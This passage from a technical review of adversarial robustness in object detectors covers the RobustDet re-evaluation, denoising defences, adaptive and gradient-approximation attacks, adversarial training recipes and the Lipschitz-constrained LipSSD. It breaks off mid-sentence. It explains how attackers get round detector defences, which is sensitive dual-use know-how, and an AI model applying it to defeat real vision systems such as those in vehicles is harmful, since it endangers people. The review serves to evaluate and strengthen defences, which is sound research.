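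An attack can defeat an ordinary detector and still be too weak to test a defended one. Dong and colleagues' attack reduced the undefended SSD to 1.8, so it must have looked strong enough. They had also checked their result with 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps, and RobustDet held up each time. But the step size was unsuitable, so adding more steps did not expose the weakness.

Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the discriminator, which they found to work only on large perturbations, so that several small updates could easily bypass it. When an attack's first step uses the whole budget, the discriminator immediately classifies the image as attacked. With steps of 2 levels, it probably still classifies the image as clean at first, and the detector applies filters that are about as fragile as an undefended SSD's. Later steps can then enlarge the perturbation without triggering the switch.

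This is plausible, but one of Dong and colleagues' own results fits it poorly. They also attacked RobustDet with 150 steps of DAG, and it kept 52.0 points. The original DAG changes each pixel value by at most half a level per step, but their version may have used larger steps. DAG's different loss may also have been less effective. Recording the discriminator's weights at each step of both attacks would help settle the question.

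Dong and colleagues knew that someone might attack the discriminator, and wrote that wrong weights "will be a disaster for the model". They added the margin as a remedy. In their tests, removing the training loss that enforces the margin lowered mAP under attack by 4.2 points. The margin therefore appeared to work, but only against attacks that did not exploit the weakness.

Dong and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to the re-evaluation. Their code repository gives instructions for reproducing the original results and contains no correction. *LipSSD* (2026) still lists RobustDet among empirical defences, as a method that reduces the conflict between clean and adversarial features.

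### Cleaning the image before detection

Another kind of defence tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the detector, so the detector needs no retraining. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, placed a small autoencoder in front of YOLOv5. An autoencoder is a network that converts an image into an internal representation and rebuilds the image from it. They trained theirs only on clean vehicle photographs from COCO, hoping it would rebuild the photograph without the noise.

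They tested it on 999 other vehicle photographs with added Perlin noise, a cloud-like pattern from computer graphics, at a maximum strength of 30 (presumably brightness levels).

| Images | mAP, IoU 0.5–0.95 | mAP, IoU 0.5 | mAP, IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.289 | 0.486 | 0.300 |
| With Perlin noise | 0.164 | 0.278 | 0.168 |
| After cleaning | 0.170 | 0.308 | 0.160 |

Cleaning recovered 0.006 of the 0.125 mAP lost to the noise, or about 5%. This gain is smaller than the 0.03 by which clean mAP varied between runs in Kang and Baek's experiments on other detectors. Cleaning helped more at the loose overlap threshold and hurt at the strict one. Song and colleagues attribute the harm to fine detail that the autoencoder loses. They did not test clean images that had passed through the autoencoder, so their results don't separate this damage from the effect of any remaining noise.

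The autoencoder may also be poorly suited to removing noise. It halves the width and height of a 400 by 400 image but stores 32 numbers at each position, so its internal representation holds 1,280,000 numbers, compared with 480,000 in the image. Nothing forces the autoencoder to discard the perturbation.

A larger autoencoder might do better, but Perlin noise would still be a weak test because it uses no information about YOLOv5 or the autoencoder. Even at nearly four times the usual budget of 8/255, it left the detector with 57% of its mAP. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test gradient-based attacks or an attacker who knows about the autoencoder.

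Such an attacker would treat the cleaner $g$ and the detector $f$ as a single network. With $z = g(x)$ as the cleaned image, the chain rule gives the gradient for the original pixels,

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(g(x))) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z \mathcal{L}(f(z)),$$

where the matrix $J_g$ describes how each cleaned pixel responds to each original one. Standard software computes this automatically for an autoencoder made of convolutions, pooling and upsampling, so PGD works as before.

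Attackers have standard ways to get around transformations that are random or have no usable gradient, although Song and colleagues repeat the common view that this is difficult. JPEG compression involves rounding, which has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, but its output closely resembles its input. An attacker can therefore run the real compression in the forward pass and compute the gradient in the backward pass as if compression had changed nothing. For a random transformation, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same averaging for physical attacks that must survive changes in lighting and camera angle.

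Kang and Baek tried ten cleaning methods on EMS-YOLO, and the best raised its mAP under attack to only 0.249, less than half the clean value.

### Why the attack must take the defence into account

Let $\delta_f$ be a perturbation computed to fool the detector alone. For the combined system, all that follows is

$$\mathcal{L}(f(g(x+\delta_f))) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f(g(x+\delta)))$$

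A test without an adaptive attack measures the left side, but security depends on the right side, and nothing limits the gap between them.

A useless defence can look successful when it is tested only with perturbations computed for the detector alone. Suppose $g$ mirrors every image left to right, and the system mirrors the resulting boxes back. Clean mAP would barely change, since detectors work about equally well on mirrored photographs. Such a perturbation would reach the detector mirrored and probably lose much of its effect. But an attacker can take any perturbation that defeats the detector on a mirrored photograph and mirror it to get one of the same size that defeats the whole system on the original.

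Real defences against printed patches have failed in a similar way. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. It found that adaptive attacks could get past existing defences to a substantial degree, although defences with complex or random components held up relatively well. How accurately a defence located patches was a poor guide to its performance, and the average precision on the attacked object was a much better one. Similarly, the good performance of RobustDet's discriminator on the attacks used in training did not make the detector robust.

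An adaptive attack can be weak. *AdROD* (2026) describes a patch defence that generates several versions of a detector and compares their objectness scores. Its adaptive test optimises a patch against 2 or 10 of these versions. One variant adds a loss term that favours agreement between their scores, so that the defence is less likely to detect the attacked object. The attack was weaker with 10 versions than with 2, and the extra term did not help. The paper attributes both results to a harder optimisation problem. But an attacker with 10 versions can use only 2 and drop the extra term, so an evaluation should report the result of the strongest attack across all settings.

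### Why AutoAttack does not carry over directly

For image classifiers, AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with fixed settings, partly solves these problems. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for classifier robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and diverse attacks.

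Two of the four attacks are versions of APGD, which adapts its step size. One raises the usual classification loss, and the other uses a ratio between differences of class scores. Multiplying all scores by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so the masking trick described earlier would not affect it. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. The last, Square, alters random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack, so it needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

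Li and colleagues decided against AutoAttack because it runs slowly on detectors and some of its attacks are specific to classification. The ratio loss and FAB assume one list of class scores per image, but a detector produces one for each of thousands of boxes. AutoAttack also counts a model as failing on an image once any of its attacks changes the label. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) points out that detectors have no such single criterion, because an attack on them can succeed in several ways. mAP can't serve as the criterion for each image because it is computed over a whole set of images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) also cites criticism that AutoAttack is sensitive to image resolution, which could matter for detectors because they usually work on larger images than classifiers.

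Computing time is a weaker objection. At the speed of Chow and colleagues' vanishing attack on YOLOv3, running 100 steps on all 5,000 COCO test images would take about five hours for each loss and starting point, which is feasible for a published defence.

Parts of AutoAttack can be adapted to detectors. APGD needs only a loss and a gradient. Kang and Baek used it on detectors and left the full AutoAttack package to future work. Square could use any score computed from the detector's boxes. In place of AutoAttack, Li and colleagues run their 20-step PGD attack on each of three losses.

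There seems to be no established detector equivalent of AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks that anyone could run on a newly defended detector under an l-infinity budget. Neither of two recent detector benchmarks provides one. Winter and colleagues offer a common framework for comparing attacks that alter the whole image, with separate measures for errors in location and class. They find that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors such as DINO. This does not make those detectors robust, since Jayasundara and colleagues' white-box attack removed nearly all of the accuracy of a version of DINO. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark covers only patches.

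### A checklist for testing a defence

Until one exists, the failures above suggest what a convincing test should include.

1. Attack the complete system, including any cleaning step or discriminator, and publish the code and weights. Others could correct the RobustDet result only because its authors had released both. Li and colleagues found a similarly weak attack in panoptic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to an object or a type of background. The published attack left an undefended model with a quality score of 12.3, and theirs left it with 1.5. They could not run their attack on the defended model because its authors had not released it.

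2. Use several losses, step sizes and random starting points, and report the lowest mAP. Each setting gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. PGD can also get stuck, and large differences between starting points suggest that it has not converged. To combine attacks, the tester can keep the most damaging perturbation for each image, judged by its loss or by the number of missed and false boxes. Some of the attacks should differ from those used in training, since *LipSSD* notes that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on a particular attack objective, budget and loss.

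3. Increase the number of steps until mAP stops falling. A result at ten steps means little if it is still changing at 100.

4. Plot mAP against the budget, starting from zero. At zero, the curve shows what the defence costs on clean images. It should never rise by more than random variation, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. It must also end near zero. At 128/255 an attacker can turn every photograph into the same plain grey, so if any real accuracy remains there, the attack is not working.

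5. Compare white-box attacks with black-box ones. An attacker with the weights can also run any black-box attack, so if a black-box attack does more damage, the white-box attack is failing, possibly because of masked gradients. Passing this check with transferred perturbations is weak evidence, since they may fail simply because the two models have learned different features. An attack that queries the defended detector directly is a better check.

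6. Report missed objects, false boxes and the total number of detections beside mAP. A defence can raise mAP by improving only low-confidence boxes, without restoring any detection that the user would see. A count alone can mislead as well, as EMS-YOLO showed by reporting many boxes that were nearly all wrong.

7. State the dataset, the input resolution and the thresholds for overlap, confidence and non-maximum suppression. Song and colleagues' autoencoder improves mAP by 0.030 at an IoU of 0.5 and lowers it by 0.008 at 0.75, so the choice of threshold alone decides whether the defence appears to help.

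## How much accuracy can adversarial training recover, and at what cost?

Adversarial training has survived re-testing better than any other defence for detectors, but it restores only part of the lost accuracy. An undefended Faster R-CNN scores an AP50 of 62.2 on clean COCO images and 0.1 under a strong white-box attack at 4/255. Li and colleagues' best adversarially trained version scores 56.5 on clean images and 33.3 under attack. Most of its advantage over earlier attempts comes from how the backbone was trained before detection training began.

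### One training step

Adversarial training minimises the expected worst-case loss instead of the clean one:

$$\min_W \; \mathbb{E}\left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta; O, W) \right]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images. One iteration with ten-step PGD at 8/255 works as follows.

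1. Draw a batch of training images with their true boxes, and start each image at a random point within the budget.
2. Attack the batch with ten PGD steps of 2 levels each, using the detector's current weights.
3. Keep the perturbations fixed, pass the attacked images through the detector once more, and compute the gradient for the weights.
4. Update the weights and go on to the next batch.

The true boxes stay the same throughout, since a perturbed pedestrian is still a pedestrian. Step 3 can treat the perturbation as a constant because the gradient with respect to the weights, taken at the worst perturbation, is also the gradient of the worst-case loss (if the loss is smooth enough). However, PGD only approximates the worst perturbation, so training lowers the loss on the perturbations that PGD finds. The attack also has to run again for every batch, because a perturbation computed against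 earlier weights may no longer fool the detector.

Ten-step adversarial training takes eleven forward and backward passes per update, while ordinary training takes one. Li and colleagues estimate that it requires about ten times as much computation as their own method.

### Reusing the gradients

The cheaper method is FreeAT, short for "free" adversarial training. A backward pass that reaches the pixels has already gone through every layer, so it can deliver the gradients for the weights at almost no extra cost. PGD training throws those away in ten passes out of eleven. FreeAT uses both gradients from every pass:

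$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\left( \delta + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}),\, -\epsilon,\, \epsilon \right), \qquad W \leftarrow W - \alpha \nabla_W \mathcal{L}$$

It repeats this $m$ times on the same batch, then starts the next batch from the resulting perturbation. To keep total compute the same as for ordinary training, it divides the number of passes through the dataset by $m$. With $m = 4$, a 24-epoch schedule therefore makes six passes through the dataset, using each batch four times in a row.

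Every step here is as large as the whole budget. A test attack with steps this large had made RobustDet look robust, so training with them was a concern. Li and colleagues tested the trained detectors with 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, and those trained with FreeAT did as well as those trained with full PGD. The table shows AP50 for Faster R-CNN on VOC at 8/255.

| Test images | FreeAT, m = 2 | FreeAT, m = 4 | FreeAT, m = 6 | PGD, ten steps |
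|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.7 | 69.7 | 64.7 | 68.9 |
| Class-loss attack | 25.7 | 32.2 | 31.1 | 32.4 |
| Box-loss attack | 45.9 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| Class-weighted attack | 26.7 | 34.4 | 33.8 | 34.6 |

All four scores are lower with six repeats than with four, possibly because the same schedule then covers the dataset only four times.

### Which loss should the training attack raise?

A detector has several losses, and the methods designed for detectors differ mainly in which of them the training attack uses.

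Zhang and Wang's method, MTD (multi-task domain), starts from a random point and takes one full-sized gradient step on the classification loss and, separately, one on the box loss. It then trains on whichever of the two resulting images has the higher total loss. Training an SSD this way lowered its clean mAP on VOC from 72.1 to 48.0 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Under Zhang and Wang's class-loss attack at 8/255, its mAP was 29.1.

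Zhang and Wang also trained YOLOv3 adversarially. On COCO it scored 24.0 on clean images and 21.5 under RAP, an attack on region proposals, with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps. This 2.5-point loss is weak evidence of robustness, because RAP is a poor test of a detector that has no proposal stage. On VOC, an undefended SSD, which also has no proposal stage, scored 6.6 under RAP but 0.0 under an attack on the box loss. Zhang and Wang report no result for the adversarially trained YOLOv3 under an attack on its own losses.

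CWAT, by Chen, Kung and Chen, trains the detector on images from their class-weighted attack, so the training also covers attacks on the rarer classes in a picture.

Li and colleagues compared MTD and CWAT with plain adversarial training, which trains the detector on perturbations that raise its whole loss. On VOC at 8/255, Faster R-CNN kept an AP50 of 18.2 with MTD, 19.1 with CWAT and 19.0 with plain training. The differences on SSD were about as small. Neither refinement seems to matter much when the attack is strong.

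The losses in these two methods leave out objectness, which YOLO scores separately. Choi and Tian added it for YOLOv4. Their method takes one gradient step on each of the three losses, keeps the resulting image with the highest total loss, and trains on it together with the clean image. They used a perturbation budget of 4/255 for both training and testing, and tested with ten-step PGD attacks on either the objectness loss or the sum of all losses. The table gives the lower of the two scores, as mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. COCO-traffic is a subset of COCO with eight classes such as cars, people and stop signs.

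| Training attack | KITTI | COCO-traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.43 | 22.17 |
| Box loss | 37.61 | 32.10 |
| Class loss | 39.29 | 31.58 |
| Objectness loss | 48.83 | 32.69 |
| Sum of all losses | 39.65 | 33.44 |
| MTD | 35.94 | 33.20 |
| Objectness-aware | 41.86 | 33.61 |

On KITTI, training against the objectness loss alone gained about 20 points over no defence and beat the full objectness-aware method by 7. On COCO-traffic, the full method was only 0.17 points ahead of plain training on the summed loss. Choi and Tian suggest that the class and box gradients conflict more on KITTI, so attacks on those two losses hinder training there. That is a reasonable guess, but they report one figure per model, don't measure how much results vary between training runs, and use a KITTI training set of only about 3,700 images.

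Choi and Tian do not report clean mAP for the trained models, so the loss of accuracy on clean images is unknown. Their attack was also probably weak. It left the undefended YOLOv4 with 28 points on KITTI and 22 on COCO-traffic, whereas the three undefended detectors that Li and colleagues attacked at the same budget kept at most 1.4 on the full COCO dataset. KITTI and COCO-traffic are easier, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. A stronger attack would probably lower the trained models' scores too.

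### Starting from a robust backbone

All of the methods above start from a non-robust backbone or random weights and try to learn robustness from detection images. Li and colleagues suspected that detection datasets are too small for this. ImageNet, the standard dataset for pre-training image classifiers, has over a million images, and other groups had already released the weights of classifiers trained adversarially on it.

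The recipe therefore changes the detector's initial weights but keeps its architecture. It loads an adversarially pre-trained backbone, then trains the whole detector with FreeAT on the detection dataset. The backbone's learning rate is a tenth of that used for the other layers, to preserve what it learned on ImageNet while the new layers train normally. The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight updates, is AdamW, the usual choice for detection transformers.

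On VOC with perturbations of up to 8/255, the undefended Faster R-CNN has an AP50 of 80.4 on clean images and 0.1 under the class-loss attack. Earlier adversarial training gives 58.5 on clean images and 19.0 under attack, while Li and colleagues' recipe gives 69.7 and 32.2. SSD gained less over earlier adversarial training, with AP50 rising from 54.8 to 58.2 on clean images and from 20.7 to 25.2 under attack. Li and colleagues attribute Faster R-CNN's larger gain to its higher input resolution, although the two detectors also differ in other ways.

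They then varied the ingredients one at a time for Faster R-CNN. SGD in the table is stochastic gradient descent, the older optimiser.

| Starting point | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean AP50 | Attacked AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet backbone | SGD | full | 44.6 | 15.7 |
| Ordinary ImageNet backbone | AdamW | full | 48.4 | 18.3 |
| Ordinary trained detector | SGD | full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
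| Ordinary trained detector | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Robust ImageNet backbone | SGD | full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Robust ImageNet backbone | SGD | one tenth | 67.9 | 31.1 |
| Robust ImageNet backbone | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Robust ImageNet backbone | AdamW | zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| Robust ImageNet backbone | AdamW | one tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |

With SGD at the full learning rate, starting from robust rather than ordinary backbone weights is enough to add 10 points under attack and 6 on clean images. With AdamW at the full learning rate, nearly all of this benefit disappears. Fine-tuning that fast seems to overwrite what the backbone had learned.

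The detector with a frozen backbone kept 30.0 points, even though the backbone was never trained on detection images, attacked or clean. Robustness gained from training to classify ImageNet photographs evidently carries over to detecting objects in other photographs. Letting the backbone adapt slowly adds only another 2.2 points.

Longer training does not make up for starting from a model that isn't robust. When Li and colleagues started from an ordinary detector and trained for up to ten times as long, robustness levelled off well below what the recipe achieved. Doubling the recipe's schedule raised clean AP50 from 69.7 to 70.1 but lowered attacked AP50 from 32.2 to 31.2, so the "modest gains" they mention are only in clean accuracy.

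### The backbone matters more than the head

On COCO, Li and colleagues applied the recipe to a two-stage detector, a one-stage detector and a detection transformer. Each cell below gives AP50 on clean images, then under the class-loss attack at 4/255.

| Detector | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, ordinary backbone | Recipe, ResNet-50 | Recipe, ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 | 55.4 / 32.4 |
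| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 | 53.8 / 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

The class-weighted attack did slightly more damage to two of the detectors, lowering FCOS to 24.0 with ResNet-50 and 30.4 with ConvNeXt-T, and DN-DETR to 27.4 and 30.9.

With the same backbone, the three designs score within 2.5 points of each other under the class-loss attack, although they turn features into boxes in very different ways. Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network of similar size, adds 4.3 to 6.9 points. The robust ConvNeXt-T was also the better classifier, with 48.8% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, compared with 36.4% for ResNet-50.

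A newer network might produce better features regardless of its robustness. Li and colleagues therefore held the architecture fixed and compared two versions of ConvNeXt-T that different groups had adversarially trained in different ways. One version reached 44.4% accuracy under AutoAttack and the other 48.8%. Detectors built on the second version kept 2.2 to 3.1 points more under attack, so better pre-training helps even when the architecture stays the same.

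One proposed explanation is that a small disturbance grows as it passes through successive layers, and a robust backbone stops it early. In a test on a ResNet-50 image classifier, adversarially training only the shallow half of the network gave 38.6% accuracy under attack, while adversarially training only the deep half gave 9.9%. The result fits the explanation, but the model tested had no detection head.

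The finding concerns the choice between head designs. Every head in the comparison was adversarially trained, so the results don't justify attaching an ordinary head to a robust backbone without further adversarial training.

Based on this finding, Li and colleagues moved computation from the head to the backbone by adding three blocks to ConvNeXt-T and making the heads narrower or shallower. AP50 rose by 0.8 to 1.6 points under the class-loss attack and by about 1 point on clean images, and the detectors ran slightly faster. These small gains required adversarially pre-training the modified backbone again.

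### Small objects

Detection of small objects remains poor even with the recipe. The figures are average precision over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, for Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 on COCO. "Small" means an area below 32 by 32 pixels.

| Object size | Ordinary training, clean | Recipe, clean | Recipe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24.3 | 15.0 | 5.6 |
| Medium | 44.1 | 32.4 | 14.9 |
| Large | 52.6 | 40.7 | 22.2 |

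Small objects lose a larger share of their accuracy than large ones, both from adversarial training and from the attack itself. Adversarial training lowers their clean score by 38%, compared with 23% for large objects, and the attack then removes 63% of the remainder, compared with 45%. The other two detectors show the same pattern under attack. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness at each size follows clean accuracy, but this is true only of the ranking. They suspect that the parts of a detector designed to help with small objects, such as the merging of coarse and fine feature maps, stop working properly. An average over all sizes hides how poorly the defence protects small objects, which for a car include the distant pedestrians it has the most time to brake for.

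### What the defence costs

The largest drawback of adversarial training is lower accuracy on clean images, which affects users even if no one ever attacks the detector. With the recipe and ResNet-50, clean AP50 falls by 10.7 points on VOC and by 12.8 to 14.3 points on COCO.

The ConvNeXt-T versions appear to lose less accuracy, but they are being compared with an ordinary detector that uses ResNet-50. Faster R-CNN with ConvNeXt-T reaches 55.4 after adversarial training, compared with 62.2 for the ordinary detector. Li and colleagues don't report an ordinarily trained detector with ConvNeXt-T, which would probably score higher than 62.2, so the loss is likely to be more than 6.8 points.

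Adversarial training now takes little computing time for anyone who can use a released backbone. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same laboratory, reports that training with the recipe on COCO took 34 hours for Faster R-CNN, 32 for DN-DETR and 26 for FCOS on eight Nvidia 3090 graphics cards. Someone who needs a different backbone must first train it adversarially on ImageNet. With the usual two or three attack steps, this takes three to four times as long as ordinary pre-training.

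The protection also depends on the kind of attack and the budget used in training. Within the l-infinity budget, the evidence is fairly reassuring. Zhang and Wang trained at 8/255 and tested at budgets from 2/255 to 10/255, and accuracy fell gradually, while the accuracy of their undefended SSD dropped from about 72 to about 4 at just 2/255. The recipe's scores are for a budget of 8/255 on VOC and 4/255 on COCO, so the COCO scores don't estimate accuracy at 8/255.

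Results against other kinds of attack are less predictable. Li, Zhu and colleagues tested l-infinity training against digital versions of a printed patch and two clothing patterns, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, that hide the wearer from a detector. Their own method, PBCAT, trains on strong perturbations in small areas of each object combined with a faint perturbation of the whole image. The scores are AP50 for detecting people.

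| Detector | Training | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | l-infinity recipe | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | l-infinity recipe | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | l-infinity recipe | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
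| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

For Faster R-CNN, l-infinity training helps against all three attacks, including the clothing patterns, which were not used in training. For FCOS it makes the patch attack considerably more effective, and for DN-DETR it gives no protection against clothing. A Faster R-CNN trained only on patches scored 35.4 points against the patch and less than 2 against either clothing pattern. Adding the faint perturbation of the whole image to its training raised these scores to 72.8, 24.9 and 19.5. An operator who expects several kinds of attack therefore has to train against them together and test each one.

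### Is the loss of clean accuracy unavoidable?

Zhang and Wang conclude that detectors face a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, as classifiers do. The FreeAT results look like such a trade-off. With the same detector, data and starting weights, increasing the repeats per batch from two to four raised accuracy under the class-loss attack by 6.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 6.0. RobustDet, which uses separate filters for clean and attacked images to avoid this trade-off, preserved clean accuracy but failed under a better attack.

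In other cases, clean and attacked accuracy improved together. The recipe raised AP50 on VOC over earlier adversarial training by 11.2 points on clean images and 13.2 points under attack. Better pre-training of the same ConvNeXt-T also raised both scores. Neither result would be possible if each point of robustness always required giving up a fixed amount of clean accuracy. Earlier detectors evidently lost more clean accuracy than they had to because their backbones had learned too little, which would be expected if robustness needs more data than accuracy does.

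The loss of accuracy on clean images also depends on the task. Li, Zhu and colleagues tested a Faster R-CNN that Li and colleagues had trained with the recipe and released, using it only to detect people. On clean images from the Inria pedestrian photographs, it scored 95.9, compared with 96.2 for the ordinary detector. On computer-generated scenes, it scored 92.5, compared with 86.4 for the ordinary detector. The features that survive an attack seem to be enough to find a person in these images, but distinguishing 80 classes of objects, many of them small or partly hidden, may also require features that an attack disrupts.

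The evidence favours the view that much of the present loss in accuracy comes from limited data and models, but it doesn't show that the loss on a task like COCO can shrink to zero. Li, Zhu and colleagues leave open whether robustness to physical attacks inherently reduces accuracy. A direct test would be to train the same backbone both ordinarily and adversarially on increasing amounts of data, build detectors on each version, and check whether the gap in clean AP50 closes. For now, anyone who applies the recipe to a varied set of objects should expect to lose 10 points or more.

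### Current YOLO versions

The literature from 2025 and 2026 appears to contain no scores under a strong l-infinity attack for an adversarially trained YOLOv8 or later version. The best evidence for the YOLO family still comes from Zhang and Wang's YOLOv3 and Choi and Tian's YOLOv4, which were both tested with attacks that were probably too weak.

Li, Zhu and colleagues left YOLO out because successful adversarial training of a detector needs an adversarially pre-trained backbone, and nobody has released one for the custom backbones that current YOLO models use. They expect their method to work on YOLO once such a backbone exists. That seems likely, since the head design mattered little in the other detectors, but it is untested.

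Two recent papers retrain newer YOLO versions, but against other threats. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) retrained YOLOv8 on attacked images of stop signs, with 416 images for each type of attack, and found that robustness varied with the attack used for training. It trained one model on a mixture of four attacks and tested it on images from the same pool, so the perturbations were apparently computed before the model was retrained, whereas a real attacker would compute new ones against the retrained model.

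*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) alternated between optimising a patch against YOLOv10 and retraining the detector on the result. Patches from later rounds generalised better than earlier ones to detectors they were not trained on. The paper concludes that adversarial training alone does not harden a detector efficiently against such patches.

Adversarial training has been studied only slightly more on detection transformers. DN-DETR has been trained with both the recipe and PBCAT, but it is small by current standards, and there are no comparable results for the large transformers that lost nearly all their accuracy under attack. PBCAT still treats the recipe as the state of the art against l-infinity attacks, and no higher score under an equally strong test has appeared since.

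## Can robustness be built in or proved?

Adversarial training protects a detector best against perturbations like those used in training. Two other approaches are designed not to depend on any particular attack. One is to build the detector from layers that cannot amplify a perturbation, and the other is to prove that no perturbation up to a set size can spoil a given detection.

### Limiting how far the output can move

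A function $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of $L$ if, for every image $x$ and every perturbation $\delta$,

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le L\, \|\delta\|_2$$

Suppose $g$ computes a detector's raw class scores and its Lipschitz constant $L$ is 1. A perturbation with an l2 norm of 3 then can't change any score by more than 3. It can lower one score while raising another, but the gap between them shrinks by at most $3\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.2. If "person" leads "background" by more than that, it will still score higher after the perturbation.

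Computing the exact constant of a deep network is intractable, but the constants of its layers give an upper limit. If layer $i$ stretches any change in its input at most $l_i$ times, then

$$L \le l_1 \times l_2 \times \dots \times l_n$$

For a convolutional layer, the limit $l_i$ is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, the most that the matrix can stretch any input. Twenty layers that each stretch a change by a factor of up to 1.5 could together stretch it by a factor of more than 3,300, but if each layer's limit is 1, the change cannot grow.

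Scaling down each layer's weights satisfies the limit but weakens the signal. If a layer stretches one direction by 2 and another by 0.5, halving its weights gives factors of 1 and 0.25. After five such layers, the signal in the second direction has shrunk about a thousandfold. Gradients shrink in the same way, so the network learns poorly.

*LipSSD* (July 2026) avoids this by making the convolutions of an SSD detector orthogonal, which means keeping all their singular values close to 1. For most layers it first divides the weights $M$ by their largest singular value and then repeats the update

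$$M \leftarrow \tfrac{3}{2} M - \tfrac{1}{2} M M^{\top} M$$

This changes each singular value $s$ to $1.5s - 0.5s^3$. When the step is repeated, a value of 0.25 becomes 0.37, then 0.53, 0.72, 0.89, 0.98 and 1.00, while a value of 1 stays at 1. The detector also replaces ReLU, an activation function that sets negative numbers to zero, with GroupSort, which sorts small groups of numbers and keeps them all. One pooling layer from the original SSD can still enlarge a change threefold, so the limit for the layers after it is 3.

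In LipSSD, the layers that feed the box-predicting head are constrained, but the head itself is not, because it is an open question how well constrained networks can predict continuous quantities like coordinates. The head can therefore amplify any change that reaches it, so LipSSD comes with no proof that a detection will survive a perturbation. Its robustness has to be measured with attacks, like that of any other detector.

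A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, controls how much accuracy the detector gives up. It enters the classification loss, where CE is the usual cross-entropy penalty for a wrong class:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\tau} = \frac{1}{\tau}\, \mathrm{CE}(\tau g(x), y)$$

Suppose the correct class scores 1 higher than the only other class. With $\tau = 1$, this gap gives a probability of 0.73, so training keeps widening the gap, which also protects against perturbations. With $\tau = 10$, the same gap gives a probability of 0.99995, so training concentrates on images that the network still gets wrong. Lowering $\tau$ on VOC reduced clean mAP and raised mAP under attack. The same happened when the attack targeted the box loss, although $\tau$ appears only in the classification loss, which suggests that $\tau$ changes the features both heads use.

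### LipSSD's results and the size of its budgets

The table shows mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. SLipSSD is a variant that rescales the layers' outputs, which raises both its clean accuracy and its Lipschitz constant. LARD is a dataset of flight-simulator images of runways seen from approaching aircraft. The attacks on the two losses take 40 PGD steps, and the vanishing attack takes 50. All the attacks have l2 budgets because the Lipschitz limit applies to that norm.

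| Dataset | l2 budget | Detector | Clean | Class-loss attack | Box-loss attack | Vanishing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| VOC | 3 | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 19.5 |
| VOC | 3 | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
| KITTI | 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| KITTI | 1 | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 76.3 |
| KITTI | 1 | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
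| LARD | 1 | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 16.0 |
| LARD | 1 | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 24.4 |
| LARD | 1 | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 47.7 |

LipSSD loses 22 points of clean mAP on VOC (20 classes), but only 3 on KITTI (three classes in this test) and 0.3 on LARD (one class). Its orthogonal layers can't start from ordinary pre-trained weights, which probably matters more when there are many classes to learn. *LipSSD* suggests that a constrained backbone pre-trained on ImageNet might recover the lost accuracy.

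These budgets can't be read as if they were l-infinity budgets. For an image with $n$ values,

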